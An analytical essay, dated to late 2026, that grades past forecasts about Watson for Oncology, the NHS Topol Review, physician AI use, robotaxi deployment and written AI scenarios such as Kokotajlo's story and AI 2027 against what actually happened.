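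*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT published in Scientific American, found that just over 50 hospitals had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, only two of them in the United States. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, had trained it by entering the treatments they would choose. In nearly six years, they and IBM's engineers had covered seven cancers. The lead trainer, Mark Kris, said treatment guidelines for advanced lung cancer had changed worldwide within a week, far faster than his team could update the system.

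Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson. Connecting it to their medical records was expensive, and without that connection someone had to type in the patients' details. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week doing this. When she asked Watson about a 73-year-old with lung cancer, it recommended a chemotherapy regimen the doctors had already chosen, though one of them found the accompanying journal articles helpful.

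MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, spent more than three years and $60 million on its own Watson adviser before shelving it. IBM had set out to automate oncologists' judgement, but the project got stuck on reading their records, which were full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes. Lynda Chin, who led the project, said that teaching a machine to read a medical record was "a lot harder than anyone thought".

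Rules and liability explain little of this failure. According to a researcher interviewed by STAT, neither South Korea nor the United States required a clinical trial before IBM sold the system. A doctor always made the final decision, so hospitals did not have to change who was responsible for treatment. The expense of connecting the system to old records was institutional friction, but the larger problem was that specialists learned little from Watson. Doctors in India and Southeast Asia, where IBM did more business, were more positive, and many said it saved them time.

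IBM sold much of its Watson Health business in January 2022 for more than $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *IBM Sells Some Watson Health Assets for More Than $1 Billion* (2022). The whole unit had about $1 billion in annual revenue and was reportedly losing money (SiliconANGLE's *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners* (2022)). Rometty's $10 billion goal was for all of Watson, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but IBM regarded health care as Watson's second-biggest market, after financial services. Rometty's own verdict was "We Never Overpromised", as quoted in Lashinsky's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty* (2019).

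IBM's 2017 announcement also included a product that checked whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. In a 16-week pilot with 2,620 patients, it ruled out the 94% who were ineligible and cut screening time from 110 minutes to 24. IBM ran the pilot with partners, so the figure may overstate the saving. Still, the product measurably reduced the time spent on a clerical task, and IBM's headline put it second to the cancer recommendations.

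### The Topol Review

The American cardiologist Eric Topol led a review for the British government of how technology would change the work of NHS staff over two decades. Health Education England's *Preparing the healthcare workforce to deliver the digital future* (2019), known as the Topol Review, contains both a timeline for ten technologies and short stories about individual staff, so readers can compare the same people's analysis with their stories.

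The timeline is a chart from 2020 to 2040, shaded to show the share of the workforce each technology would affect, from under 20% to 80% or more. According to *Dr. Eric Topol* in Becker's Hospital Review, smartphone apps and genome reading would affect at least 80% of NHS staff by 2025, and speech recognition and language processing would do so by 2030. The reviewers did not define "affected". They shaded the chart by how much they thought each technology would change care, and inferred the share of staff from that. On any ordinary reading, though, genome sequencing had not changed the work of four in five NHS employees by 2025.

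Each story follows one person through 2009, 2019 and 2029. In 2029 Salma, a paramedic, travels to emergencies in a self-driving ambulance. Self-driving vehicles are not among the ten technologies in the chart, so the analysis includes no date for them. Tom, a nurse, receives alerts about his patients from an AI platform.

In the third story, set in 2029, Sarah is a children's doctor, and most of her patients had their whole genomes sequenced at birth. If her patients' ages are spread evenly up to 16, half of them were born before about 2021. So the NHS would have had to sequence nearly every baby from 2021, two years after the review appeared, and it did not. The writers seem to have pictured what a baby born in 2029 would be offered and forgotten that Sarah's older patients were born years earlier. However, Sarah specialises in metabolic disease, so her patients may be more likely than other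 children to have been sequenced early.

The reviewers were too cautious about remote consultations, which they expected to become routine within a decade. The pandemic began the following year. Health Education England's follow-up, the *Topol Review* (2023), acknowledges that care changed "beyond our expectations" and puts the share of GP consultations held remotely at 70% at the peak. That was an emergency measure, so the peak is weak evidence about routine use. But NHS organisations that had been adopting video and telephone appointments slowly and unevenly switched within weeks when they had no alternative.

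Speech recognition is the clearest example of the contrast between analysis and story. Hospitals had been slow to adopt it for writing notes, probably, the reviewers thought, because doctors could not accept the error rates. Newer systems were better. An emergency department in northern England had saved three minutes per patient, so the reviewers cautiously assumed a saving of one minute. Over 340 million GP consultations, that is 5.7 million hours a year, the working time of about 3,200 GPs. Emergency departments and outpatient clinics bring the total to about 4,000 doctors. The same calculation for AI that reads scans gives the working time of 500 radiologists.

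By the reviewers' estimate, automated note-taking would free eight times as much of doctors' time as automated image reading. Yet no computer writes up a consultation in the 2029 scenes for Tom, Salma and Sarah. Paperwork appears only in the earlier years of Sarah's story, when she complains about paper records and fax machines.

### What American doctors use AI for

In comparable figures from American Medical Association surveys, the share of physicians using AI professionally rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in early 2026. The 2026 survey listed 17 uses instead of 15, which may have raised the last figure slightly. The association reports 81% for 2026, more than double the 2023 figure, but that includes the 9% of physicians who did not know which AI tools their practice offered, an answer that was not available in 2023.

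The average number of AI uses per physician rose from 1.1 to 2.3, counting physicians who used none. Among users, the average rose only from about 2.9 (1.1/0.38) to 3.2 (2.3/0.72). Nearly all the growth therefore came from new users, who on average seem to have adopted about as many uses as earlier users.

The survey also shows which tasks physicians use AI for. The last column gives the change in log-odds.

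| Task | 2024 | 2026 | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% | 1.45 |
| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 20% | 30% | 0.54 |
| Billing codes, charts and visit notes | 21% | 28% | 0.38 |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% | 1.05 |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% | 0.86 |
| Translation | 14% | 18% | 0.30 |
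| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% | 0.41 |

Most of these tasks are paperwork. Physicians use AI more for visit notes than for diagnostic help, but this was already true in 2024, and its use for notes has not grown faster since then. The survey combines notes with billing codes in one category, which may hide faster growth in AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. The survey also measures how many physicians use a tool, not how many minutes they save, so it cannot be used to test the Topol Review's estimate of one minute per patient.

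Whether the review's forecast for speech and language tools is on course depends on which uses count. For visit notes, reaching 80% would take about six more rises as large as the last one, so 2030 looks too early. But language processing also includes research summaries, chart summaries and draft replies. Counting those, well over half of American physicians may already use the technology, and 80% by 2030 could even prove too slow. However, the forecast was for all NHS staff, including porters and receptionists, whose use may differ from that of American doctors.

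The fastest-growing use is looking up medical research. Khosla argued in 2012 that computers should take over diagnosis, partly because no doctor could read the latest 5,000 articles on heart disease. Doctors now have computers do that reading but still make the diagnosis themselves. Watson for Oncology also supplied journal articles with its recommendations. Both Khosla's argument and Watson included the help with research that doctors came to want, but only in support of the computer's own diagnoses or recommendations.

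Among physicians who considered AI diagnostic help relevant to their practice, 45% said in early 2026 that they already used it or expected to within the year. The figure was 61% for visit notes and 70% for research summaries. Each percentage excludes physicians who considered that task irrelevant, so the next survey can test these forecasts only if it reports results for the same group.

### Notes and autonomous diagnosis

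Doctors can check an AI scribe's notes in much less time than it would take to write them, because they heard the patient themselves. A tired doctor may still sign without reading and miss an allergy that the software left out. A diagnosis is harder to check because the doctor often has to repeat much of the reasoning to be sure the program was right, which is why some radiologists found that AI added to their work.

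An AI scribe changes liability little because the doctor still signs the note. If a program diagnoses patients on its own, somebody else has to accept responsibility for its mistakes. The American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory measures by how much each would encourage them to adopt AI. Clear rules on liability had the best average rank, and 31% of physicians put them first.

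American regulators generally treat a program that only writes up a visit as administrative software, so it can be sold without clearance as a medical device, but a program that diagnoses alone has to meet the FDA's higher standard, as IDx-DR did. A scribe also doesn't require insurers to agree to a new payment, because the clinic bills for the same visit as before and keeps the time saved.

| | AI scribe | Watson for Oncology | IDx-DR, for diabetic eye disease |
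|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the output | The doctor who saw the patient | Cancer specialists | Nobody, unless it refers the patient |
| Who answers for errors | The doctor | The doctor | Its maker, if the clinic follows the label |
| American clearance | Generally not needed | No trial required | Needed, on its own performance |
| Effect on the clinic's work | Less typing | Often more typing | No specialist needed to read the image |

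Watson had the same advantages as a scribe in checking, liability and clearance, but hospitals still gained too little from it. Light regulation lets a product spread quickly if it also saves somebody time, and neither condition seems to be enough alone.

Some autonomous care had begun before the Topol Review, which describes an online chlamydia service where patients take their own swabs and complete an automated consultation that ends in an electronic prescription. Staff help by telephone and direct people to a clinic if necessary. Early results were comparable to those of ordinary care, and the reviewers expected the patients still seen in clinics to have more complex needs. The review also describes a fully automated therapy programme for insomnia with effects similar to those of face-to-face treatment.

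The chlamydia service, the insomnia programme and IDx-DR each handle a single condition, and the two that can refer patients to a person do so when a case does not fit. These limits make it possible to test them and to say in advance whom they are for. The reviewers classed the chlamydia service as a web app, and it depended more on a reliable test and a standard antibiotic than on intelligence. Dr. Algorithm, by contrast, was supposed to deal with whatever problem the patient had. A general chatbot can attempt that, but a regulator could not approve one for unsupervised use with a short list of suitable patients on the label.

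## Self-driving cars

Like IDx-DR, driverless taxis work only within set limits, since each operator chooses the streets where its cars run. Many people who made predictions between 2015 and 2017 left out such limits and expected cars that would take their owners anywhere, or taxi fleets that would replace private cars.

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 set by the standards body SAE International. At level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver must always watch the road. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, and the driver takes over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no driver within a defined area or set of conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere. It is often unclear which level a forecaster meant.

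### Promises and figures

John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in 2016 that autonomous cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In *Lyft Co-Founder*, a reprint of his essay, he also wrote that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major American cities by 2025. He expected autonomous cars to drive fixed routes in 2017 and changeable routes at low speed in 2018, according to Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016). Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota in 2021, when the five years ended.

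Business Insider estimated that there would be 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. The World Economic Forum (2017) repeated the number without defining the term. Courtney (2016) explained in *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* that Business Insider's definition covered any car that could accelerate, brake and steer with limited or no action by the driver, which included Teslas and Mercedes already on sale. Business Insider expected fully autonomous cars from 2019, but thought the law would still require a person behind the wheel. It did not expect large numbers of driverless cars until well after 2020.

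On that definition the forecast was too low. Carmakers sold 11.2 million cars with level 2 features in 2020, 78% more than in 2019, according to *Level 2 autonomous driving Q4 2020 and full year 2020* (2021) by the market research firm Canalys. Sales over the two years totaled more than 17 million. Canalys added that these are not self-driving cars, but most people who saw the original number would have thought it referred to self-driving cars.

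Another firm, Frost & Sullivan, expected only about 180,000 self-driving cars to ship by 2020, according to Business Insider. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 55, probably because the firms counted different things. For later years, Fortune (2016) reported an IHS Automotive forecast of nearly 21 million self-driving cars worldwide by 2035, while NOLN's *20 Million Driverless Cars May be on the Road by 2025* reported a forecast of 20 million fully autonomous cars by 2025. That year has passed, and there are only thousands of such cars.

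Journalists turned such dates into vignettes. The Observer, a British newspaper, told readers that from 2020 they would each be a "permanent back-seat driver". Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, predicted in 2014 that his son would never need a driving licence, because self-driving cars would be everywhere by the time the boy was old enough to drive in 2019. In 2019, Urmson predicted only that there might be thousands of them on the road by 2024.

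The rides available at the time were much more modest. When Uber began carrying passengers in "driverless" taxis in Pittsburgh in 2016, each car had a test driver and an engineer in the front seats. Prospect's *The driverless car delusion* reports that on one reporter's trip the test driver had to intervene at least four times.

### RethinkX's scenario

Arbib and Seba (2017) wrote a much fuller scenario, *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, for the think tank RethinkX. They predicted that fleets of electric robotaxis would provide 95% of US passenger miles within ten years of regulators approving autonomous vehicles. They assumed approval in 2021, and expected robotaxis to reach that share by 2030 and the number of passenger vehicles on American roads to fall from 247 million to 44 million by the same year.

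In Arbib and Seba's scenario, people switch to robotaxis mainly because of cost. A robotaxi, they calculated, would be four to ten times cheaper per mile than a new car, because it would be in use at least ten times as much as a private car and would last 500,000 miles. Once robotaxis had 10% to 20% of the market, more passengers would bring more cars and shorter waits, which would attract more passengers. Petrol stations and repair shops would close, making private cars more expensive and less convenient to keep.

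*Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030* accounted for institutions and habits. It predicted that the oil industry would lobby against approval and warned that up to 5 million people could lose their jobs. It also discussed people's love of driving, but predicted that savings of $5,600 a year for the average family would overcome it, and that states which refused approval would give way after seeing their neighbours benefit. Its adoption timeline starts with regulatory approval. It took the engineering almost for granted, assuming that manufacturers would begin building fully autonomous vehicles in 2017 and that regulators would decide how much of that ability anyone could use.

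The scenario's model requires approval of level 5 cars, but nobody yet claims to have built one. The scenario therefore allowed for delay by regulators but not by engineers, whereas critics usually expect the opposite mistake.

RethinkX still publishes the prediction in *Transport-as-a-Service*, with the 95% figure and the ten years from approval but without the 2030 date. The forecast therefore cannot be proved wrong until ten years after approval, which has no agreed date.

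### Dutch scenarios

*Driver at the wheel* (Gelauff, 2015) presents four scenarios from the Netherlands Institute for Transport Policy Analysis, which differ in the level of vehicle automation and in how much people share vehicles. The scenarios have no time horizon, so they cannot be wrong about the speed of deployment.

Milakis, Snelder and colleagues (2017), in *Development and transport implications of automated vehicles in the Netherlands*, did give dates. The five Delft University of Technology researchers ranked the forces that could affect automated vehicles by importance and uncertainty. They expected technology to matter most, followed by government policy, and considered both hard to predict. They then wrote four scenarios, one for each combination of fast or slow technological development with supportive or restrictive policy. Each researcher estimated the numbers separately,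 the group averaged them, and fifteen outside experts reviewed the drafts. They had finished an earlier version, *Development of automated vehicles in the Netherlands*, in April 2015, two years before RethinkX's scenario appeared.

| | Supportive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast engineering | Full automation on sale in 2025; 11% of vehicles automated in 2030 | On sale in 2030; 4% of vehicles in 2030 |
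| Slow engineering | On sale in 2040; 3% of vehicles in 2030 | On sale in 2045; 1% of vehicles in 2030 |

Most automated vehicles in 2030 would be at level 3. Estimates of the share of vehicles that would be automated in 2050 range from 7% to 61%, most of them fully automated.

In these scenarios, slow engineering delays full automation by fifteen years, while restrictive policy delays it by five, whether engineering is fast or slow. But policy has a large effect on adoption once the cars go on sale. With fast engineering, automated vehicles make up 61% of vehicles in 2050 under a supportive government and 26% under a restrictive one.

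The most interesting scenario now is the one that combines a supportive government with slow technical progress. In it, the Dutch government pays for research and for roads that communicate with cars, but weather, cyclists and pedestrians are harder to handle than carmakers assumed. Level 3 cars kill pedestrians in European cities in 2026, and governments restrict these cars to motorways until the technology improves. Full automation arrives in 2040.

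Milakis and colleagues also cite a 2014 forecast by the transport researcher Todd Litman, who based it on how long air bags, automatic transmission and hybrid engines had taken to spread. He concluded that if fully automated cars went on sale in 2020, they would take ten to thirty years to dominate car sales in the United States and another ten to twenty to do most of the driving. They would reach that point between 2040 and 2070, so even his earliest date is ten years later than RethinkX's.

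### Brooks's no-earlier-than dates

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most were about what would not happen before a given year. He predicted that no driverless taxi service with fixed pick-up points would open in a major American city before 2021, and that such services would not reach ten major cities before 2025 or 50 of the 100 largest before 2028. He also predicted that no service would let passengers choose where to get in and out until at least 2032.

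In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall, though people had considered him a pessimist in 2018. He also reprinted a 2017 list of 20 predictions by executives and others in the industry. By his grading, none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true.

A no-earlier-than date is wrong only if the event happens before it. Someone who wrote "not before 2100" beside every item would have a perfect record so far, so Brooks's success on these entries shows mainly that he was not too pessimistic. His dates for the spread of self-driving cars from city to city are more impressive because they were close to the actual dates. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was operating in five American cities at the end of 2025 and in 14 by late 2026.

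His 2032 date is harder to judge. Brooks wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had described, eight years earlier than he predicted. He did not count it as fulfilling his prediction because the cars can ask remote staff for help, and he thinks a driverless car should not need to. If it does count, his prediction that matters most to passengers was far too pessimistic.

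Remote staff give the car instructions, such as which way to face, or confirm what it should do, but they do not steer it. Brooks uses a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 to show how much can depend on these staff. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign but sometimes request confirmation first. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and cars waiting for answers blocked junctions. Waymo paused the service and later said it would change the software to make its cars handle power cuts more decisively. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

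Brooks wrote that cars were believed to ask for help every few miles. Such requests seem much rarer in California's figures for the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles, or one every 206 miles and about four for every 100 rides. The state may not count questions that staff answer while the car keeps moving, which would explain part of the gap.

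Advising a car also differs from driving it, because one person can answer questions from many cars. A car that has to ask for approval during a ride does not fully replace a driver, but it still does almost all the driving. Brooks's objection is stronger as a point about cost and emergencies, when every car may need help at once, than as a reason to say that nothing he predicted has happened.

### Sixty-seven timelines

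Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues, in *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, tested whether the optimism extended beyond famous examples. The US National Science Foundation funded the study, but the researchers were university staff. They searched four databases for work published from 1990 to September 2022 and found 2,421 results. They read 633 in full and found predictions about passenger vehicles in 100 of them. Most of these repeated someone else's prediction, so the researchers traced the originals and found 67 timelines from 43 sources.

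They found that no mass-deployment timeline had been met, but many of the dates, such as those for shares of the vehicle fleet in 2030 or 2050, were still in the future. Their separate list of 36 company predictions is easier to grade, and they marked 23 as missed by September 2022. BMW, Volvo and Ford had each promised some form of automated vehicle for 2021, and Tesla had missed dates in every year from 2017 to 2021. The list came from press searches and was not exhaustive, so it may favour bold promises that attracted coverage.

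Companies expected self-driving cars sooner than researchers and public agencies did. The median company prediction put them four years away, compared with six in the published studies. Both groups were too early, but companies were further off. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that financial interests made companies optimistic, and that outsiders relied on the history of other technologies because they lacked current information.

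In the published studies, the average prediction was also that people could buy or ride in a level 4 car in 4.3 years, even though the average prediction for when the technology would work was 6.5 years. The two averages come from different sources, and the second is based on only two predictions. Agrawal and colleagues think the more cautious writers avoided giving a date for commercial use. If so, the dates for commercial use came mostly from optimists.

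### Rides and operators in 2026

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a record, according to Hubbard. That is about 51,000 a day. If the state's roughly 39 million residents each make three trips a day, about one trip in 2,300 is in a Waymo.

The share of distance is smaller still. Waymo's cars drove about 17 million miles with passengers in California in the third quarter, an annual rate of about 69 million. Doubling this to allow for other states, and again to allow for two passengers per car, gives roughly 280 million passenger miles. Arbib and Seba put total American travel at 4 trillion passenger miles at the start of their transition, so the share is about 0.007%, compared with 95% in four years' time in their scenario.

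Waymo aimed to provide a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In September it provided about 357,000 a week in California. Brooks quotes an estimate that 71% of Waymo's roughly 1,840 cars were in California in August 2025. If rides were split between states as the cars were then, the national total would be about 500,000 a week, half the target. Waymo has since opened in more cities, so the total could be higher, but probably not double.

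Other American operators are much smaller. At the start of 2026, Amazon's Zoox was giving free rides in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco in vehicles with no steering wheel. Tesla had announced a fleet of 30 cars in Austin, which it planned to expand to 60, and kept an employee in the front seat during customer rides. In China, Baidu had only plans when the World Economic Forum described the field in 2017. It now runs a driverless taxi service and competes with smaller companies such as Pony.ai.

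| Prediction | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Business Insider: 10 million cars with at least driver assistance | 2020 | Passed by 2020 |
| Zimmer: most Lyft rides in autonomous cars | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving division that year |
| Zimmer: private cars nearly gone from major US cities | 2025 | Did not happen |
| Arbib and Seba: 95% of US passenger miles in robotaxis | 2030 | About 0.007% |
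| Milakis and colleagues: 1% to 11% of Dutch vehicles automated | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Brooks: driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo is in 14 cities |

Kokotajlo's 2021 story, which has no self-driving cars by 2026, was right about cars that people own and wrong about taxis.

### Technical and institutional delay

Agrawal and colleagues call the lack of consistent regulation the most critical barrier, especially at the federal level. Many people in the car industry agree, but they have a reason to blame regulators for dates their companies missed. The researchers note that only 19 states had passed laws on testing by July 2022, and infer that more than half the states did not permit it. But their own history shows that a state without a law on automated vehicles has not necessarily banned them. California had no such law in 2010 when Google revealed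 that it was testing cars on public roads, and the tests were legal because a person sat ready to take over.

Regulators caused some delay. California's Department of Motor Vehicles was expected to miss its 2015 deadline for writing rules, according to Business Insider's *Self-Driving Cars Will Really Take Off In 5 Years*. Companies could not charge passengers while testing. Waymo and General Motors' Cruise applied for permission to charge in May 2021 and had received it for parts of San Francisco and San Mateo County by 2022. In August 2026 the state allowed Waymo to expand to San Diego and Sacramento.

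The size of the market seems to have mattered more than the strictness of the rules. Arizona regulated the cars more lightly than California, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. But by August 2025 Waymo had about 400 cars in Phoenix and 1,300 in San Francisco and Los Angeles combined. If permits had been the main obstacle, Phoenix should have moved far ahead of California.

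Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads by 2010, and it took about ten years to open a driverless service to the public where the rules were light. San Francisco took about two years longer. Even if regulators caused all of the extra time, they account for about a sixth of the twelve years. In the Dutch scenarios, restrictive policy accounts for five of the twenty years between the earliest and latest dates, or a quarter. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that most of the delay before the first driverless services was technical.

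The two kinds of delay overlap. California's officials were late partly because they doubted that the cars could handle rare events, a problem the engineers were still working on. Society also decides how safe a driverless car must be before it may carry passengers. A more tolerant public might have accepted the cars of 2017, so some of the apparent engineering delay was the time needed to meet a high safety standard.

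Rare events still cause trouble for self-driving cars. Brooks describes a Waymo that tried three times in November 2025 to squeeze past a delivery truck on his steep street while a long load hung off the back of the truck. He stood in front of the car to stop it. He thinks any human driver would have turned round, and suspects a remote worker eventually told the car to do so.

Accidents can lead companies to shut down self-driving services. Cruise was the first company to run a regular service in the centre of a major city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road after a car with a human driver had hit her. According to Brooks, Cruise was not fully open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024. Other companies had already left for financial reasons. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and Ford took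 a $2.7 billion loss when it gave up on full self-driving in 2022.

Early predictions also tended to leave out the work of mapping. Business Insider noted that most driverless cars of the time stopped working without maps and GPS. Operators still send cars with human drivers into a new area before they offer rides there. Each city therefore needs its own preparation, much as each hospital has to validate a radiology program on its own scans. This technical work slows deployment even when the software is good.

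Fleets are also expensive. Waymo raised $5.6 billion to expand into new cities, and in May 2025 it announced it was building 2,000 more cars in Arizona. Arbib and Seba's scenario needs about 26 million robotaxis by 2030, since private petrol cars make up the other 40% of its 44 million vehicles. They saw no supply constraint because each robotaxi would do the work of many private cars. But 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. A car that is empty for nearly half its miles costs almost twice as much per mile of paid travel as one that always carries a passenger.

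### Growth after the cars worked

Waymo operated in one city when it opened to the public in 2020, three at the start of 2025, five by the end of that year and 14 by late 2026. In January 2026 Brooks expected it to reach ten by the end of the year, so the expansion was, unusually, faster than a sceptic had predicted. His 2028 date would prove too pessimistic only if Waymo or its competitors reached 50 of the largest cities by the end of 2027, which still looks unlikely.

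Rides within California have grown less steadily. September's total was 50% higher than a year earlier, but weekly rides were only about 8% above their April peak. In July and August they fell to about 288,000 a week, after Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Hubbard thinks the pause may explain the dip. Miles driven nearly doubled over the year, so the fleet seems to have grown faster than demand for rides.

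Reported collisions fell from 291 to 201 between the second and third quarters, even though the cars drove 18% more miles. The third-quarter rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles, which includes even minor contact, was the lowest in the seven quarters of comparable data. Accidents are a weaker reason for slow growth than they were in 2023, while permits, fleet costs and demand are now more important.

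If robotaxis' share of passenger miles follows a logistic curve, going from 0.007% to 95% means raising the log-odds by about 12.5. To do that by the end of 2030, as RethinkX forecast, the share would have to multiply about twentyfold every year until robotaxis were common. If it grew 50% a year, as Waymo's rides in California have, it would reach 95% in about 31 years, in the late 2050s. If it doubled every year as more cities opened, it would take 18 years, until the mid-2040s. These projections assume that growth continues at the same pace and that nearly everyone eventually gives up driving. Both dates fall within Litman's range of 2040 to 2070 for when robotaxis and other automated cars will do most of the travel.

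## Written scenarios of general AI, graded

Unlike a robotaxi forecast, which concerns one product, a story about general AI covers dozens of developments, so it can be too fast about some and too slow about others in the same year. Three long scenarios contain enough dated claims to sort these errors by stage of deployment: Kokotajlo's 2021 story, *AI 2027*, and *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024.

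### What 2026 Looks Like

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* identifies 35 statements in Kokotajlo's text for 2022 to 2024 that could reasonably count as predictions.

| Year in the story | Statements | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| All three years | 35 | 19 | 7 | 9 |

After correcting the published totals, 54% of the statements were correct. Accuracy fell for predictions further ahead, from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The published totals of 6 wrong and 8 partly right omit two statements. A commenter noticed the error but wrongly raised the total to 37.

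The grader scored each statement from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient) for difficulty. The reported average correctness is 1.43, but the counts in the table give 1.34. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 on the same scale in an earlier exercise, but his predictions looked 36 years ahead on average, so the comparison makes Kokotajlo look better than it should.

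All these figures are rough. The grader spent about an hour in total, less than two minutes per statement, and relied mostly on intuition with an occasional web search. Some statements, such as "the hype is building", were almost certain to come true. Lifland commented on the scores but did not check them all. The grader also had an AI model without web access score the first two years. Its correctness scores differed from the grader's by 0.75 points on average, on a scale where the best and worst scores are two points apart.

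The grader thought the claims about technology held up better than the claims about society, and listed two misses as the worst, one of them about chatbots. In the 2024 part of *What 2026 looks like*, chatbots have already attracted most of the people who enjoy them, so growth has slowed. Growth did slow for a time after ChatGPT's first 100 million users, but Kokotajlo was wrong to think the market was nearly full. He had described chatbots as fun but not very useful, which would limit their audience. In terms of a logistic curve, he set the ceiling too low.

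Kokotajlo has not defined regular use, either for the hundreds of millions of chatbot users in the story or for the billions he now estimates. Counting daily users would give a much lower number than counting monthly users, but even one billion would be more than he predicted.

The other missed prediction was that chip factories would end the shortage in 2024. The grader found that seven factories had opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

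Kokotajlo's largest error may be his forecast about propaganda. By 2026 in his story, AI-written persuasion and AI censorship have divided the internet into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Mormons have built a "Christian Coalition" with its own email program, social network and payment system. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically gotten this wrong.

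Kokotajlo says that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be using moderation to favour the left, and he assumed that they would use AI to do more of it and that conservatives would leave. Instead, such moderation became unfashionable, and some of the companies came to support Donald Trump. This explanation has little to do with institutional friction. He used to say that governments and parties had been slower to adopt the technology than he feared, but he is no longer sure of that. He thinks AI propaganda may be as common as he predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run such campaigns do not publish their results. If so, nobody can grade this prediction yet.

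The outside grading stopped at 2024, but the story also describes 2026. Its main claim for that year, that AI assistants finally work for serious economic tasks, has held up well. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025 and more than $2.5 billion by the following spring. Kokotajlo did not predict how many people would use assistants at work, so Gallup's finding that 16% of American employees use AI daily is not evidence for or against his forecast.

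One of the story's assistants is a companion that plays video games with its owner. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had not thought about the cost. A model has to process a great many images to follow a game in real time, and the feature would bring in little extra revenue. A rough calculation in 2021 would have revealed the problem. The technology could in principle do what he described, but no company had a good reason to sell such a companion.

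Kokotajlo also wrote that by 2026 the stock market would be "going crazy" about the new products, but that they would not have accelerated world economic growth, just as the internet had not. McKinsey's survey, in which the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%, is consistent with this. Predicting no change is easier than predicting a change, but he did distinguish investors' excitement from economic output, which people who expect fast progress often fail to do.

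| Stage or condition | In the 2021 story | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025 | Cicero, an AI player, did about as well as people in 2022, when they did not know it was an AI | Three years too slow |
| Availability | Assistants that act for their users arrive in 2025 and 2026 | They did | Small |
| Adoption | Hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026 | Billions, by Kokotajlo's estimate | Too slow |
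| Supply of chips | New factories end the shortage in 2024, and another begins in 2026 | The shortage never ended | Too fast |
| Economic effect | No faster growth by 2026 | No clear sign of faster growth | Small |

The grade for the chip prediction depends on whether the grader checks a single year or the whole path. Someone who looked only at 2026 would find the predicted shortage and mark the story correct, even though the relief predicted before then never came.

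The story also ends before its most extreme events. Kokotajlo meant to continue it but "chickened out", as he wrote in the AI Futures Project's post introducing *AI 2027*. He has since said the next part would have shown AI taking over in 2027. His good record therefore covers the five years in which he expected AI to behave most like an ordinary technology.

### The 65% figure

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the part of *AI 2027* set in 2025. It estimated a pace multiplier for each of 15 numerical predictions, grouped the predictions into categories such as computing power, and averaged the categories. The results ranged from 58% to 66%, and the group summarised them as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 multipliers directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

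The difference comes largely from weighting. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. As an invented example, suppose there are five categories, with computing power exactly on pace and the other four averaging 56%. Weighting the categories equally gives (1 + 4 × 0.56)/5, or 65%. Weighting the predictions equally gives computing power almost half the weight, and the average rises to (7 + 8 × 0.56)/15, or 77%. These averages are close to the group's two results.

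The group prefers the lower figure because it is less sure what a given amount of computing power will produce than how much companies will buy. That is a good reason if the aim is to track what AI can do, but a higher figure is better for judging whether the industry is building data centres on schedule.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 0.19 |
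| Annualised revenue of the leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
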